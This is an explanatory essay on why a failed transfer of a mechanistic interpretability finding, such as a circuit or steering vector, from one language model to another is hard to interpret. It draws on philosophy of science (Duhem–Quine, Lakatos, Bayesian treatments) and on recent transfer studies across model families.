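# Why a failed transfer of an interpretability finding is hard to interpret

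## What it means for an interpretability finding to hold in another model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside a neural network, such as which parts do which jobs and what information the network holds at each stage of a computation. Developers design the training process, but the network learns its inner workings from data, so researchers have to find out by experiment what it has learned to do. They mostly work on one model at a time. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observed that the vast majority of this research had covered only three families of models, and they called it a "somewhat open question" how far the findings extend to others.

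A team first reports a finding on one model, the original model, and someone later tests it on a different model, the target model. The transfer fails if that test does not show the reported effect. A failed transfer can have several causes, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the models work and what researchers claim about them.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a block called an MLP, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. Activations are the numbers the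 model computes along the way for a given input. Weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input.

Much later work follows the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At each token position there is a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output back in:

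stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Because the outputs add up, a head in layer 3 can directly affect a head in layer 20. In many experiments, researchers also add something to the residual stream themselves.

The coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with all the weights that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So the 200th number in one model's stream doesn't correspond to the 200th number in another's, and the two streams may not even have the same length. A team therefore can't copy a direction's numbers from one model to another, and has to either rebuild the direction in the target model or fit a map between the two streams.

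### Kinds of finding

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples, such as true and false sentences, to predict the label from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations, and that only an intervention can show whether the activations affect the output.

A steering vector is such an intervention. It is a direction that researchers add to the activations at some layer:

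h′ = h + λv

Here h is the residual stream, v is the direction and λ is the injection strength. Researchers often compute v by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. Adding the resulting "refusal direction" makes a model refuse harmless requests.

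A circuit is the set of components that carry out a task. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". It traces the answer, "Mary", to 26 attention heads in seven classes. One class, the name-mover heads, does the last step by attending to the right name and copying it to the end. To test a circuit, researchers replace the activations outside it with activations from an altered sentence whose right answer is "John". If the model still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", the circuit is faithful, meaning that it accounts for the behaviour.

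Findings of this sort can be stated in terms of features from a sparse autoencoder. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train this second, small network to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. They call these entries features, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. But the dictionary depends on the text used to train it. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which dictionaries trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good entry for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat-formatted text did. So when a team can't find a feature in a target model, the dictionary may lack an entry for something the model does represent.

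### Four readings of "it transfers"

In an invented example, a team studies how model A fills in currencies in contracts. If a contract prices a car in euros and then says "the deposit is 500", the model should continue with "euros". The team reports that one head marks the most recent currency word and another, head 5 in layer 14, copies it. The team also builds a "euro" direction by subtracting the average activations on dollar contracts from those on euro contracts. Adding this direction makes model A write "euros" in most dollar contracts. If a second team then studies model B and claims that the finding transfers, the claim can mean any of four things, from the strictest to the loosest.

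| Reading | What it claims about model B | Invented result in B |
|---|---|---|
| Same component | Head 5 in layer 14 copies the currency word | No |
| Same kind of component | Some attention head, wherever it sits, copies the currency word | No: a dozen heads and two MLPs each do a little of the copying |
| Same algorithm | B marks the most recent currency word and then copies it, whichever parts do the work | Yes |
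| Same effect of the intervention | Adding a euro direction, built in the same way, makes B write "euros" in dollar contracts | Yes |

The second team could accurately report from these results either that the finding failed to transfer or that it transferred well, depending on what it means by "transfer".

A researcher can learn almost nothing from a failure on the same-component reading. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. There is therefore no reason to expect head 5 to do the same job even in a copy of model A trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Which head does a job can also change while a single model is being trained. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed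 Pythia-160m, a small open model, through its training. One head became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens of text and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and performance on the task stayed steady.

Most claims of transfer therefore concern function. Trott lists five axes along which two circuits might correspond and treats function as the minimal standard. Tigges and colleagues found name-mover heads and two other classes from the John-and-Mary circuit in every Pythia model they analysed for it, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One further class was missing from the smallest model. The expected heads generally carried more than 50% of each step's effect, and more than 70% for the final step. The finding held if transfer means using the same algorithm, although the smallest model would count as a partial failure if every class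 of head had to be present. The evidence is narrow, since the task is simple and all Pythia models share an architecture and training data.

Finding the same kind of head in another model does not establish that the model uses the same algorithm. *Some common confusion about induction heads* describes how this mistake happens. "Induction head" can mean a head that, on repeated text, attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, or it can mean a head that does this through one particular two-step mechanism. A team may identify heads by the behaviour and then assume they use the mechanism.

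For the loosest reading the largest test so far is that of Armstrong and colleagues. They carried refusal directions between 11 models from five families, in all 110 ordered pairs, and compared each carried direction with one built in the target model itself:

recovery = (effect of the carried direction − baseline) ÷ (effect of the target's own direction − baseline)

Armstrong and colleagues fitted a linear map between two models' residual streams to carry the refusal direction from one to the other. A recovery of 100% means that the transferred direction works as well as the receiving model's own. Average recovery was 54% with a map fitted on ordinary questions, 102% after they added 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data, and 2% with a map fitted only on school mathematics problems. Random directions recovered 1% at most. The same finding in the same models therefore transferred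 fully, by about half or hardly at all, depending on the text used to fit the map. Armstrong and colleagues take the successful transfer as evidence that the mechanism corresponds between the models. That is reasonable for the direction itself, but they did not compare circuits, and two models could respond alike to steering along a direction and still reach a refusal by different steps.

### Re-running, re-implementing and transferring

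A team can check a finding by running the original code on the original model, by writing its own code and applying it to the original model, or by testing a different model. Only the third is a transfer. A different model here means a different model instance, which Trott defines by its architecture, starting parameters and training dataset, so even a retrained copy counts.

The usual vocabulary does not distinguish these checks. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, call re-running "dependent reproducibility" and re-implementing "independent reproducibility", and they note that some researchers use "reproducibility" and "replicability" with the meanings reversed. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, swapped its own definitions of the two words (ACM, *New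 Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). A report that a finding "did not replicate" may therefore refer to any of the three checks.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced a finding and also tested whether it transfers. The finding concerns prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where a model can either recall the fact ("Apple") or copy the falsehood ("Google"). A few specialised attention heads reportedly determine which it does. They first repaired the original code and ran it on the original models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. They found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small met the stated condition that the model can recall the fact. After they filtered the prompts, the main findings held, and rescaling two heads in GPT-2 small raised the share of factual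 answers from 5% to 46%.

Dotsinski and colleagues then tested Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model from Meta. Recall and copying still competed, but only one head strongly promoted the false answer, and comparable interventions raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Because the reproduction had succeeded, a simple bug in the code is unlikely to explain the weak result. They could not say whether Llama spreads the computation over more heads or whether their method for reading its intermediate layers misses the heads that matter.

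Many transfer tests are run without first reproducing the original result. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that re-ran 30 interpretability projects and tested whether their findings extended to new models and data. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, often from model loading or mismatched array shapes. The rate for published human work may well be lower, because AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects and a project passed an item only if it passed in all three automated runs. Still, a team that takes code like this straight to a new model will not know which problems were already in the code.

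### The prediction behind a transfer test

A team that expects an effect in the target model is making four assumptions. The transfer could fail because any one of them is false.

- The finding is true of the original model. If it is not, the original result was an artifact, produced by the method, by selection or by an error. The euro direction might have made every currency word likelier, with nobody checking for "yen".
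- The finding extends to the target model. If it does not, the models differ. Model B might infer the currency from the country in the address.
- The team carried the pipeline over correctly, meaning everything between the model and the reported number: prompts, data, intervention, settings, scoring and code. Model B might split "euros" into two tokens, while the scoring code looks for one.
- The settings are adequate for the target model. If they are not, the usual reason is that the second team searched less for working settings than the first. In the tests by Armstrong and colleagues, the injection strength that a model needed ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 times the typical size of its activations, and one model responded only at a deeper layer than the rest.

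If all four assumptions hold, the effect should appear. If it does not, we can conclude only that at least one of them is false, a difficulty known in philosophy of science as the Duhem–Quine problem. A positive result is easier to interpret. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports the same five analyses, under the same protocol, on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In both models, searches limited to one subtype of word relation again found nearly all the heads that a general search found. Unless the pipeline produces such patterns by itself, a result like this supports all four assumptions together.

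Chance is a fifth explanation, and the second team should rule it out before considering the other four. Suppose that the euro direction works in model B on one contract in five, and the team tries ten contracts. The probability that it sees no successes is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With fifty contracts, the probability is about one in 70,000. Samples can easily end up small, because researchers can study how a model does a task only if the model can do it. When Dotsinski and colleagues applied a second dataset of more than 8,000 items to GPT-2 small, filtering left 228 prompts, and the subject category with the largest shift contained nine.

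### Checks on a developer's claims

These distinctions matter in practice when a company reports a finding about the inside of its own model, for example that a probe can detect when the model is deceiving a user. Outsiders usually cannot re-run the experiment. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) notes that providers of closed models may change them without documentation, after which nobody can independently replicate an earlier study. Interpretability experiments are usually impossible for outsiders even before such a change, because an ordinary programming interface returns text and not activations. Outsiders therefore turn to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and alter. Their check then tests whether the finding transfers to another model, even if they only wanted to replicate the original result.

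If outsiders can't find the same result in another model, the developer can reply that the models differ. This may be true, but it is an easy reply to make because only the developer can test it. A regulator who always accepts it has no outside check on the developer's claims, but treating every negative result as a refutation will sometimes mean rejecting a safety tool that works. If the developer has published the original model's weights, outsiders can reproduce the finding in that model before testing it in others.

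## Why a negative result does not say which assumption failed

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of science, described the Duhem–Quine problem in 1906. He argued that a physicist cannot derive a prediction from a single hypothesis without also making assumptions about the instruments, the conditions of the experiment and the rest of physics.

Let H be the hypothesis under test, A1 to An the auxiliary assumptions (everything else that the team needs to derive the prediction) and E the predicted result. The argument then runs:

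1. If H and A1 and A2 … and An are all true, E occurs.
2. E does not occur.
3. Therefore H is false, or A1 is false, or A2 is false … or An is false.

A negative result would refute H outright if the first line contained only H, but scientists never have such a line, as Earp and Trafimow (2015) point out in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*. In the euro example, H might be that model B has a euro direction that controls which currency it writes, and the auxiliary assumptions might be that the layer (A1), the injection strength (A2) and the scoring code (A3) all suit model B. If B still writes "dollars", the team could logically give up any of the four.

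The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes Duhem's own example, which concerned light. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault built an apparatus to compare the speeds and found that light was faster in air. Duhem accepted that this refuted Newton's optics as a whole, but he thought physicists could have kept the idea that light consists of particles and changed another assumption, such as one about how water acts on them.

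Duhem believed that only theoretical physics had this problem. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge, and he included everything a person believes among the assumptions being tested, even mathematics and logic. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees none could keep that belief by concluding that they are on a different street or hallucinating. Quine held that we can keep any statement "come what may" if we change enough of our other beliefs. A researcher could therefore keep believing in the euro direction by concluding that the graphics card malfunctioned or, as a last resort, by revising arithmetic.

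### When it is reasonable to save a hypothesis

Few philosophers dispute the logic, but they disagree about what a researcher may reasonably believe after a negative result. Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, separates two readings of Quine's claim. He considers the first, that people are able to hold on to any belief, true but uninteresting. The second is that holding on is always rational. To support it, Quine would have to show that the rules of good reasoning never favour one response over another, and Laudan finds no such argument in Quine's work.

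Laudan also distinguishes making a theory compatible with an awkward result from making it help to explain that result. A team that drops the assumption "our settings suit model B" has made H compatible with the null result. To explain the null result, the team would have to say which setting was wrong and how it hid the effect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for this reply. In Quine's picture, the rules of good reasoning are beliefs we could revise like any others. This may save Quine's position as a theory of knowledge, but it gives little help to someone defending an interpretability finding, because both sides in such a dispute normally accept the same rules.

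The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell good rescues from bad ones. He called a rescue progressive if the changed assumption leads to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if it only accounts for the failure. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory, they kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier worked out where an eighth planet would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers tried the same approach when Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, did not exist. Mercury's orbit remained unexplained until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

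In a transfer test, blaming a failure on low injection strength is a progressive rescue if the team names a better strength and then finds the effect at that strength on fresh prompts. It is degenerating if each new failure only leads the team to suggest another strength. The Vulcan case shows that a sensible rescue can still turn out to be wrong, so the criterion is of limited use when a team first gets a null result. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, Mayo (1996) notes a further weakness: a scientist can defend any core theory "progressively", as Lakatos himself conceded.

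In 1991, Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin challenged two related theses. The seminar slides *Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin* (2020) list them: every successful theory has a rival with the same observable consequences, and no conceivable evidence could settle the choice between theories. Laudan and Leplin replied that a theory's observable consequences depend on the auxiliary assumptions and instruments available at the time, so two theories that agree on every test today may disagree once somebody establishes a new auxiliary assumption.

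This reply works best where researchers can check an auxiliary assumption by itself. A team can test its scoring code on a hundred hand-labelled contracts without assuming anything about euro directions, and if the code passes, A3 is unlikely to be the assumption that failed. Leplin later relied heavily on this kind of independent confirmation. A critical article on his work, *Empirical equivalence and underdetermination*, objects that he inconsistently admits only auxiliary assumptions that fit theories already confirmed. The objection matters less for scoring code than for theories of the universe, but some assumptions in interpretability are hard to check separately. For example, a team cannot easily confirm that it chose the right layer in model B before it has found the effect there. Some ties may therefore persist, even though Laudan and Leplin showed that a tie can end.

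### Two kinds of underdetermination

*What is an informative replication?* (Uygun-Tunc, 2026) applies these ideas to replication and distinguishes two forms of underdetermination. It is holistic when a researcher cannot tell whether a negative result counts against the hypothesis or an auxiliary assumption. It is contrastive when several rival hypotheses fit the evidence equally well.

A failed transfer usually involves both a holistic and a contrastive problem. The holistic problem, which comes first, is to decide whether the effect is absent from the target model or the test missed it. If the effect is absent, the contrastive problem is to decide whether the models really differ or the original study contained an artifact, since either would explain the absence. Uygun-Tunc argues that researchers have to deal with the holistic problem first, since they cannot use a result that might come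 from a faulty measurement to decide between theories.

She also treats underdetermination as a matter of degree. Nobody can list every auxiliary assumption, but most make no noticeable difference to the result, so the degree depends on how many of the important ones could still plausibly explain it. Her main example is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control on one task leaves less of it for the next. Large preregistered replications failed to find the effect, and three explanations remained plausible: some of the original studies were too small, the researchers had made wrong assumptions about how to produce and measure depletion, or the original results were false positives.

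Uygun-Tunc therefore recommends that a replication target one auxiliary assumption, named in advance. If a team changes the model, the prompts, the layer and the scoring all at once and finds nothing, any of these changes could be responsible. This advice is hard to follow in a young field. Irvine (2021), in *The role of replication studies in theory building*, points out that researchers need a lot of theory to design a replication whose failure critics can't simply dismiss. Psychologists who test a new population need to know how it might respond to the original materials, but often don't. Interpretability researchers have a similar problem when they choose a layer and an injection strength for a new model. Irvine suggests treating such studies as exploration that helps build the missing theory, not as verdicts on the original finding.

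### Mitchell's case against failed replications

The psychologist Jason Mitchell went much further in *On the evidentiary emptiness of failed replications* (2014), arguing that failed replications have no meaningful scientific value. He reasoned that a vast number of practical mistakes can ruin an experiment, and that every scientist makes them. In his view, the most likely explanation for a failed replication is therefore always that the replicator made a mistake, and we learn nothing about the effect from the failure.

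He anticipates the reply that the replicators followed the published method. A cook can follow a recipe closely and still produce a worse dish, because recipes leave out what experienced cooks know. Method sections have similar gaps. His own laboratory pleads with volunteers not to cough or wiggle a foot in the brain scanner, but never mentions this in its papers. He also argues that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. In his view, positive evidence has "infinitely more" value than negative evidence.

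The recipe argument applies well to interpretability, where a team may know from weeks of trial and error which prompts and layers give clean results. The swan argument is weaker, because a positive experimental result is a noisy measurement that may be mistaken, while someone looking at a black swan can hardly be wrong about it. Mitchell's conclusion holds only if mistakes produce null results far more readily than false positives, and he gives little reason to believe this. One mistake he admits is analysing a dozen copies of the same brain images instead of images from different people. That error would tend to create a false positive, because random noise repeated in every copy would look like a consistent effect.

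Uygun-Tunc recounts the history of N-rays, which shows that such errors can also survive replication. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new form of radiation, and many French researchers confirmed it. All of them judged by eye whether a dimly lit thread had become brighter. During a demonstration, Robert Wood secretly removed the prism that was supposedly the source of the rays, and the observers kept reporting them.

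Mitchell accepts that researchers who are flexible enough in collecting and analysing data can produce any result, including false ones, so he wants them to specify their designs in advance. But if the literature already contains spurious effects, as he also accepts, careful replications that find nothing are one way to locate them. He is more convincing when he asks doubters to explain how the original result came about, because a team that finds the bug behind a positive result learns much more than one that only fails to repeat it.

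### What a null does to the probabilities

We can use Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, to work out how much a null result should count, even if experiments often go wrong. The numbers in this example are invented. H is "the effect is present in the target model", with a probability of 0.6 before the test. K is "the method and settings are adequate", with a probability of 0.7, independent of H. The chance of a positive result is 0.9 if both are true, 0.2 if the effect is present but the method is inadequate, and 0.05 if the effect is absent.

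K requires only that the method be adequate, so K can hold even though some of the theory behind the method may be false. Dethier (2019), in *How to do Things With Theory*, argues that scientists generally use auxiliary hypotheses this way, as tools whose reliability matters. For instance, a steering vector represents a concept as a single direction in the residual stream. Even if this is only roughly accurate for model B, the vector could still reveal the effect nearly every time.

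The test comes out negative. To update, multiply the prior probability of each case by the chance of a null in that case:

| Case | Prior | Chance of a null | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect present, method adequate | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.042 |
| Effect present, method inadequate | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.144 |
| Effect absent, method adequate | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.266 |
| Effect absent, method inadequate | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.114 |
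| Total | 1.00 | | 0.566 |

The new probability of H is the sum of the two products where the effect is present, divided by the total:

(0.042 + 0.144) ÷ 0.566 ≈ 0.33

In the same way, K falls to (0.042 + 0.266) ÷ 0.566, or about 0.54. The team should doubt both the effect and its own method more than before.

How far H falls depends on how much the team trusted the method. If K had started at 0.95, H would have dropped to about 0.18. The constant bungling Mitchell describes corresponds to a very low K. With K at 0.1, H falls only from 0.6 to about 0.54, so he is right that a null from an unreliable test means little. A null would be uninformative only if it were exactly as likely with the effect as without it.

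He is also right, on these numbers, that positive results are stronger evidence than null results. With K back at 0.7, a positive result is about 14 times as likely if the effect is present as if it is absent (0.69 against 0.05). A null result is about three times as likely if the effect is absent as if it is present (0.95 against 0.31). But this advantage depends on false positives being rare. If a long search through settings raised the chance of a false positive from 0.05 to 0.4 and changed nothing else, a positive result would be less than twice as likely with the effect as without it.

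### Why some hypotheses survive a failed prediction

In the example, the null result lowered the probability of H more than that of K, but the reverse can easily happen. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, examines a case from nineteenth-century astronomy. Observations showed that the moon's motion was gradually speeding up. Laplace seemed to have derived this from Newton's theory, but Adams later found an error in the mathematics, and the observations then conflicted with the theory. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and other influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter.

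Dorling estimates that a typical astronomer gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6. After the conflict came to light, Bayes's theorem puts the theory at 0.897 and the assumption at 0.003. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, they end at 0.56 and 0.067, so the theory's higher starting probability doesn't explain why it survives. It survives because almost none of the rival theories could explain the moon's motion either, at least without also giving up the assumption about the earth's rotation.

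Dorling contrasts this with the social sciences, where plausible rival theories often predict the awkward result. Marx expected workers' living standards to decline under capitalism. They rose, as rival theories would have predicted, which counted against his theory. A failed transfer is more like Marx's case than Newton's, because the rival to "the effect is present in model B" is "the effect is absent", which predicts a null result 95% of the time in the worked example. A researcher who defends the effect by citing Neptune therefore needs a separate reason to suspect the method.

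Michael Strevens, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), isolates the part of the change that comes purely from learning that a hypothesis and its auxiliary assumption can't both be true. If the two are independent beforehand, the new probability of the hypothesis is:

P(H) × (1 − P(K)) ÷ (1 − P(H) × P(K))

With the priors of 0.6 and 0.7, this gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.31 after a failure. Raising the prior on K to 0.95 lowers that probability to 0.07, because a failure counts more against the hypothesis when the method is better established. The figures in the worked example were higher, at 0.33 and 0.18, because there an adequate method still misses a real effect one time in ten, so the hypothesis and K can both be true despite a null result.

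Mayo objects to this whole approach because a Bayesian can pick prior probabilities after the fact that make whatever the scientists decided look rational. The worked example is open to the same complaint, since nobody measured the 0.7. A defender of the finding could choose 0.3 and report that the probability of H had fallen only to 0.48. The calculation is still useful for showing two teams that they disagree about K, but it can't replace evidence about the method itself, which they can then collect.

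### Repeated failures

A defender can always blame one failed replication on a mistake by the replicator, but this becomes harder after ten failures. Earp and Trafimow imagine an admirer of the original researcher who thinks the finding is 50 times as likely to be true as false. Each failed replication multiplies these odds by the ratio of the chance of failing if the finding is true to the chance of failing if it is false. They choose ten ratios between 0.5 and 0.8, so that no single failure lowers the odds by more than half. After all ten, the odds are down to 0.54, and even the admirer should think the finding more likely false than true.

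Better checks make each failure stronger evidence. In the worked example, the ratio is about 0.33 with K at 0.7 and about 0.14 with K at 0.95. A replication can provide this stronger evidence without copying the original in every detail. Earp and Trafimow discuss a famous experiment on whether hints of old age make people walk more slowly. The original team timed people with stopwatches. A later team used laser beams, which leave less room for human error, so its failure to find the effect was more convincing.

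Multiplying the ratios in this way assumes that the replications do not share mistakes. Suppose that five teams test the target model and all get nulls, and that K has a probability of 0.7 for each team. If their methods are adequate or inadequate independently, the probability of H falls from 0.6 to less than 0.01. If all five use the same code and settings, so that K is true for all of them or for none, it falls only to about 0.16. Interpretability teams often reuse published code and default settings, so counting failed transfers can overstate the evidence against a finding.

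### A tie between two explanations

So far the example has treated the absence of the effect as a single possibility. Suppose that its probability of 0.4 consists of 0.15 for an artifact in the original study and 0.25 for a real difference between the models. If both predict the null equally well, the first null changes the probabilities as follows:

| Explanation | Before the null | After the null |
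|---|---|---|
| Effect present, method adequate | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Effect present, method or settings inadequate | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Real difference between the models | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Original finding an artifact | 0.15 | 0.25 |

A real difference is now the most likely explanation, but only because it started out more likely than an artifact. The ratio of artifact to difference was 0.6 before the test (0.15 ÷ 0.25) and is still 0.6 after it. Further null results would make both explanations more probable at the expense of H, without changing the ratio between them. The same hundred failures can therefore make someone who suspected an artifact more confident of an artifact, and someone who expected the models to differ more confident of a difference.

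The ratio does change if a null is more likely under one explanation than the other. For example, if a bug in the scoring code produced the original result, a second team that uses the same code may get the same false positive in the target model. Suppose this makes the chance of a null 0.5 under the artifact explanation and leaves it at 0.95 under a real difference. The ratio then falls from 0.6 to about 0.32. A null from the original code is therefore mild evidence against a bug in that code, while a null from newly written code leaves the ratio unchanged. To separate the explanations properly, the team needs a test whose outcome depends more strongly on which one is true, such as a stricter version of the experiment on the original model, where an artifact should disappear and a real effect should remain.

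## When the two models really differ

A null result in a second model may mean that the two models really do work differently. Training starts a network from random weights and adjusts them little by little until the network predicts its training text well. Many sets of weights would do this about equally well, and nothing in the process favours the set that another model reached. Two models can therefore behave alike through different mechanisms, or have the same mechanism in different places.

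### Where the differences come from

Even two models that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights, can use different heads for the same task. Differences in training data can matter more, because a model learns whatever helps to predict its text. If each contract in model A's training text uses only one currency, copying the last currency word works well. If the contracts in model B's text often give an address but no currency, training will favour learning which country uses which currency.

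A larger network can divide a task among many attention heads or contain several methods for it. Models also differ in architecture, which determines the available components, and in how their tokenizers split text. Llama 3's tokenizer splits the number 1923 into two tokens, "192" and "3", while the Qwen and Gemma tokenizers split it into four digits, so even comparing two numbers is a slightly different task across these models. Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, can also alter a mechanism or add one. Researchers who study whether models detect injected concepts therefore compare models at different stages of training.

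### Five ways for mechanisms to correspond

If a head in layer 20 of model B copies currency words, it matches the head in layer 14 of model A in some respects and not in others. Trott modelled the five axes of correspondence on the way neurophysiologists match cell types across brains by function, timing, wiring and gene expression. Applied to the euro example, they give five separate claims:

| Axis | Claim about model B |
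|---|---|
| Functional | Some head copies the currency word |
| Developmental | The head appears after about as much training text as in A |
| Positional | The head sits in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Relational | The head reads from another head that marks the latest currency word |
| Configurational | The head occupies a similar region of the space of possible weights |

Agreement on the axes other than function is not required, but it makes it more plausible that the two mechanisms are the same.

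Trott tested two of the axes, development and position, on a very simple kind of head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. Each head gets a score:

R = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)] ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence and A(i,j) is the share of attention the head gives to token j when processing token i. A head that always puts all its attention on the previous token scores 1. Trott computed this score on English stories for Pythia models of 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each size, at 16 points in training.

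In models of every size, the heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The curves of the highest score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier, and their scores rose faster and peaked higher. The heads' position varied much more than their timing. In the 14M models they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and across sizes they tended only weakly towards the middle layers.

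The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that start low and rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. The results on position, but not those on timing, also changed when Trott scored the heads differently. And the scores measure only where a head attends, so its contribution to the model's predictions, the functional axis, remains untested. Even so, a team that looked only in layer 3 of a retrained Pythia-14M could miss a head that had formed in layer 4.

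### Differences of size within one family

Tigges and colleagues traced the John-and-Mary circuit across the Pythia models in 2024 and found similarly regular timing, with name-mover heads emerging after 2 to 8 billion tokens. The algorithm also stayed much the same, but some details changed with size. Larger models used larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. One class of head had the opposite effect from the one in GPT-2 small. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of words that have already appeared, and in GPT-2 small they lowered the score of the right name. In the Pythia models they mostly lowered the score of the wrong name, which helped. A team that expected the GPT-2 effect would have reported a failed transfer, even though the heads were there and still suppressed repeated words.

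Tigges and colleagues warned that harder tasks might allow more varied solutions. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied one such task, working out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. For example, "lamb" means the meat in "marinated lamb" and the animal in "friendly lamb". They looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning, then changed the sentences, in one test by putting "kind of" between the two words and in another by having a verb settle the meaning instead of an adjective.

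In Pythia-14M, the heads that had seemed to specialize in word meaning performed poorly under these changes, while several heads in Pythia-410M kept attending to the right word. Switching off the selected heads hurt performance more clearly in the small model. Part of this difference in mechanism may simply be a difference in ability, although size is the obvious explanation because the two models share their training data. The 14M model was bad at the task: distances between its internal representations accounted for only 15% of the variation in how closely people judged the meanings to be related, against 52% for the 410M model. A team that compares two models should first check that both can do the task.

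### Differences between families

Two model families usually differ in data, architecture, tokenizer and post-training at once. Dotsinski and colleagues found that heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-2 small. They could at least discount size as the full explanation, because Pythia 6.9B is almost as big as Llama and does have specialised heads.

The researchers could not rule out their own method, the logit lens, as an explanation. The lens takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the calculation that normally turns the final layer's output into scores for the next token. This shows which answer scores higher at that layer. In Llama, the lens showed almost nothing in the first 15 layers, and about half of the final score for either answer appeared in the last layer. This could mean that Llama does most of its computation at the end, or that it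 stores the answer earlier in a form the lens cannot read. Earlier research had suggested that the lens is unreliable for larger models.

The widest comparison of a single circuit comes from Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*. They asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", which each model answered correctly at least 98% of the time. To find the parts responsible, they ran a question whose answer is "No" and replaced one head's output with what that head produces when the two numbers are swapped. A score of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means it shifted the model all the way to "Yes".

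In Qwen2.5-3b, two heads in layer 24 scored 0.37 and 0.20, and the next best scored 0.07. Bhardia and colleagues then plotted the residual stream along the two directions in which it varied most. Questions with the answers "Yes" and "No" overlapped at the input to layer 24 and formed separate groups at the input to layer 25, which suggests that the two heads compute the answer rather than just pass it on. The other three Qwen models showed the same pattern, with one or two important heads in a single layer.

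In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the two groups began to separate before the layer with the highest-scoring head. In Llama they were already separate at layer 13, and that head is in layer 15. In Gemma they began to separate around layer 18, seven layers before the top head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these models compute the answer earlier and spread the computation over many components.

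The head scores support this for Gemma, where the best three heads scored 0.08, 0.07 and 0.07, but not for Llama, where the top head scored 0.23 and the next 0.09. That gap is wider than in Qwen2.5-7b, where the top two scored 0.22 and 0.13. The case for Llama therefore depends on the layer at which the groups separate, and the plots show only the two largest directions of variation. The Qwen models may represent the answer in earlier layers along a smaller direction, which a probe at each layer could reveal. Bhardia and colleagues also acknowledge that their tools detect localised features and could miss a circuit that is spread out.

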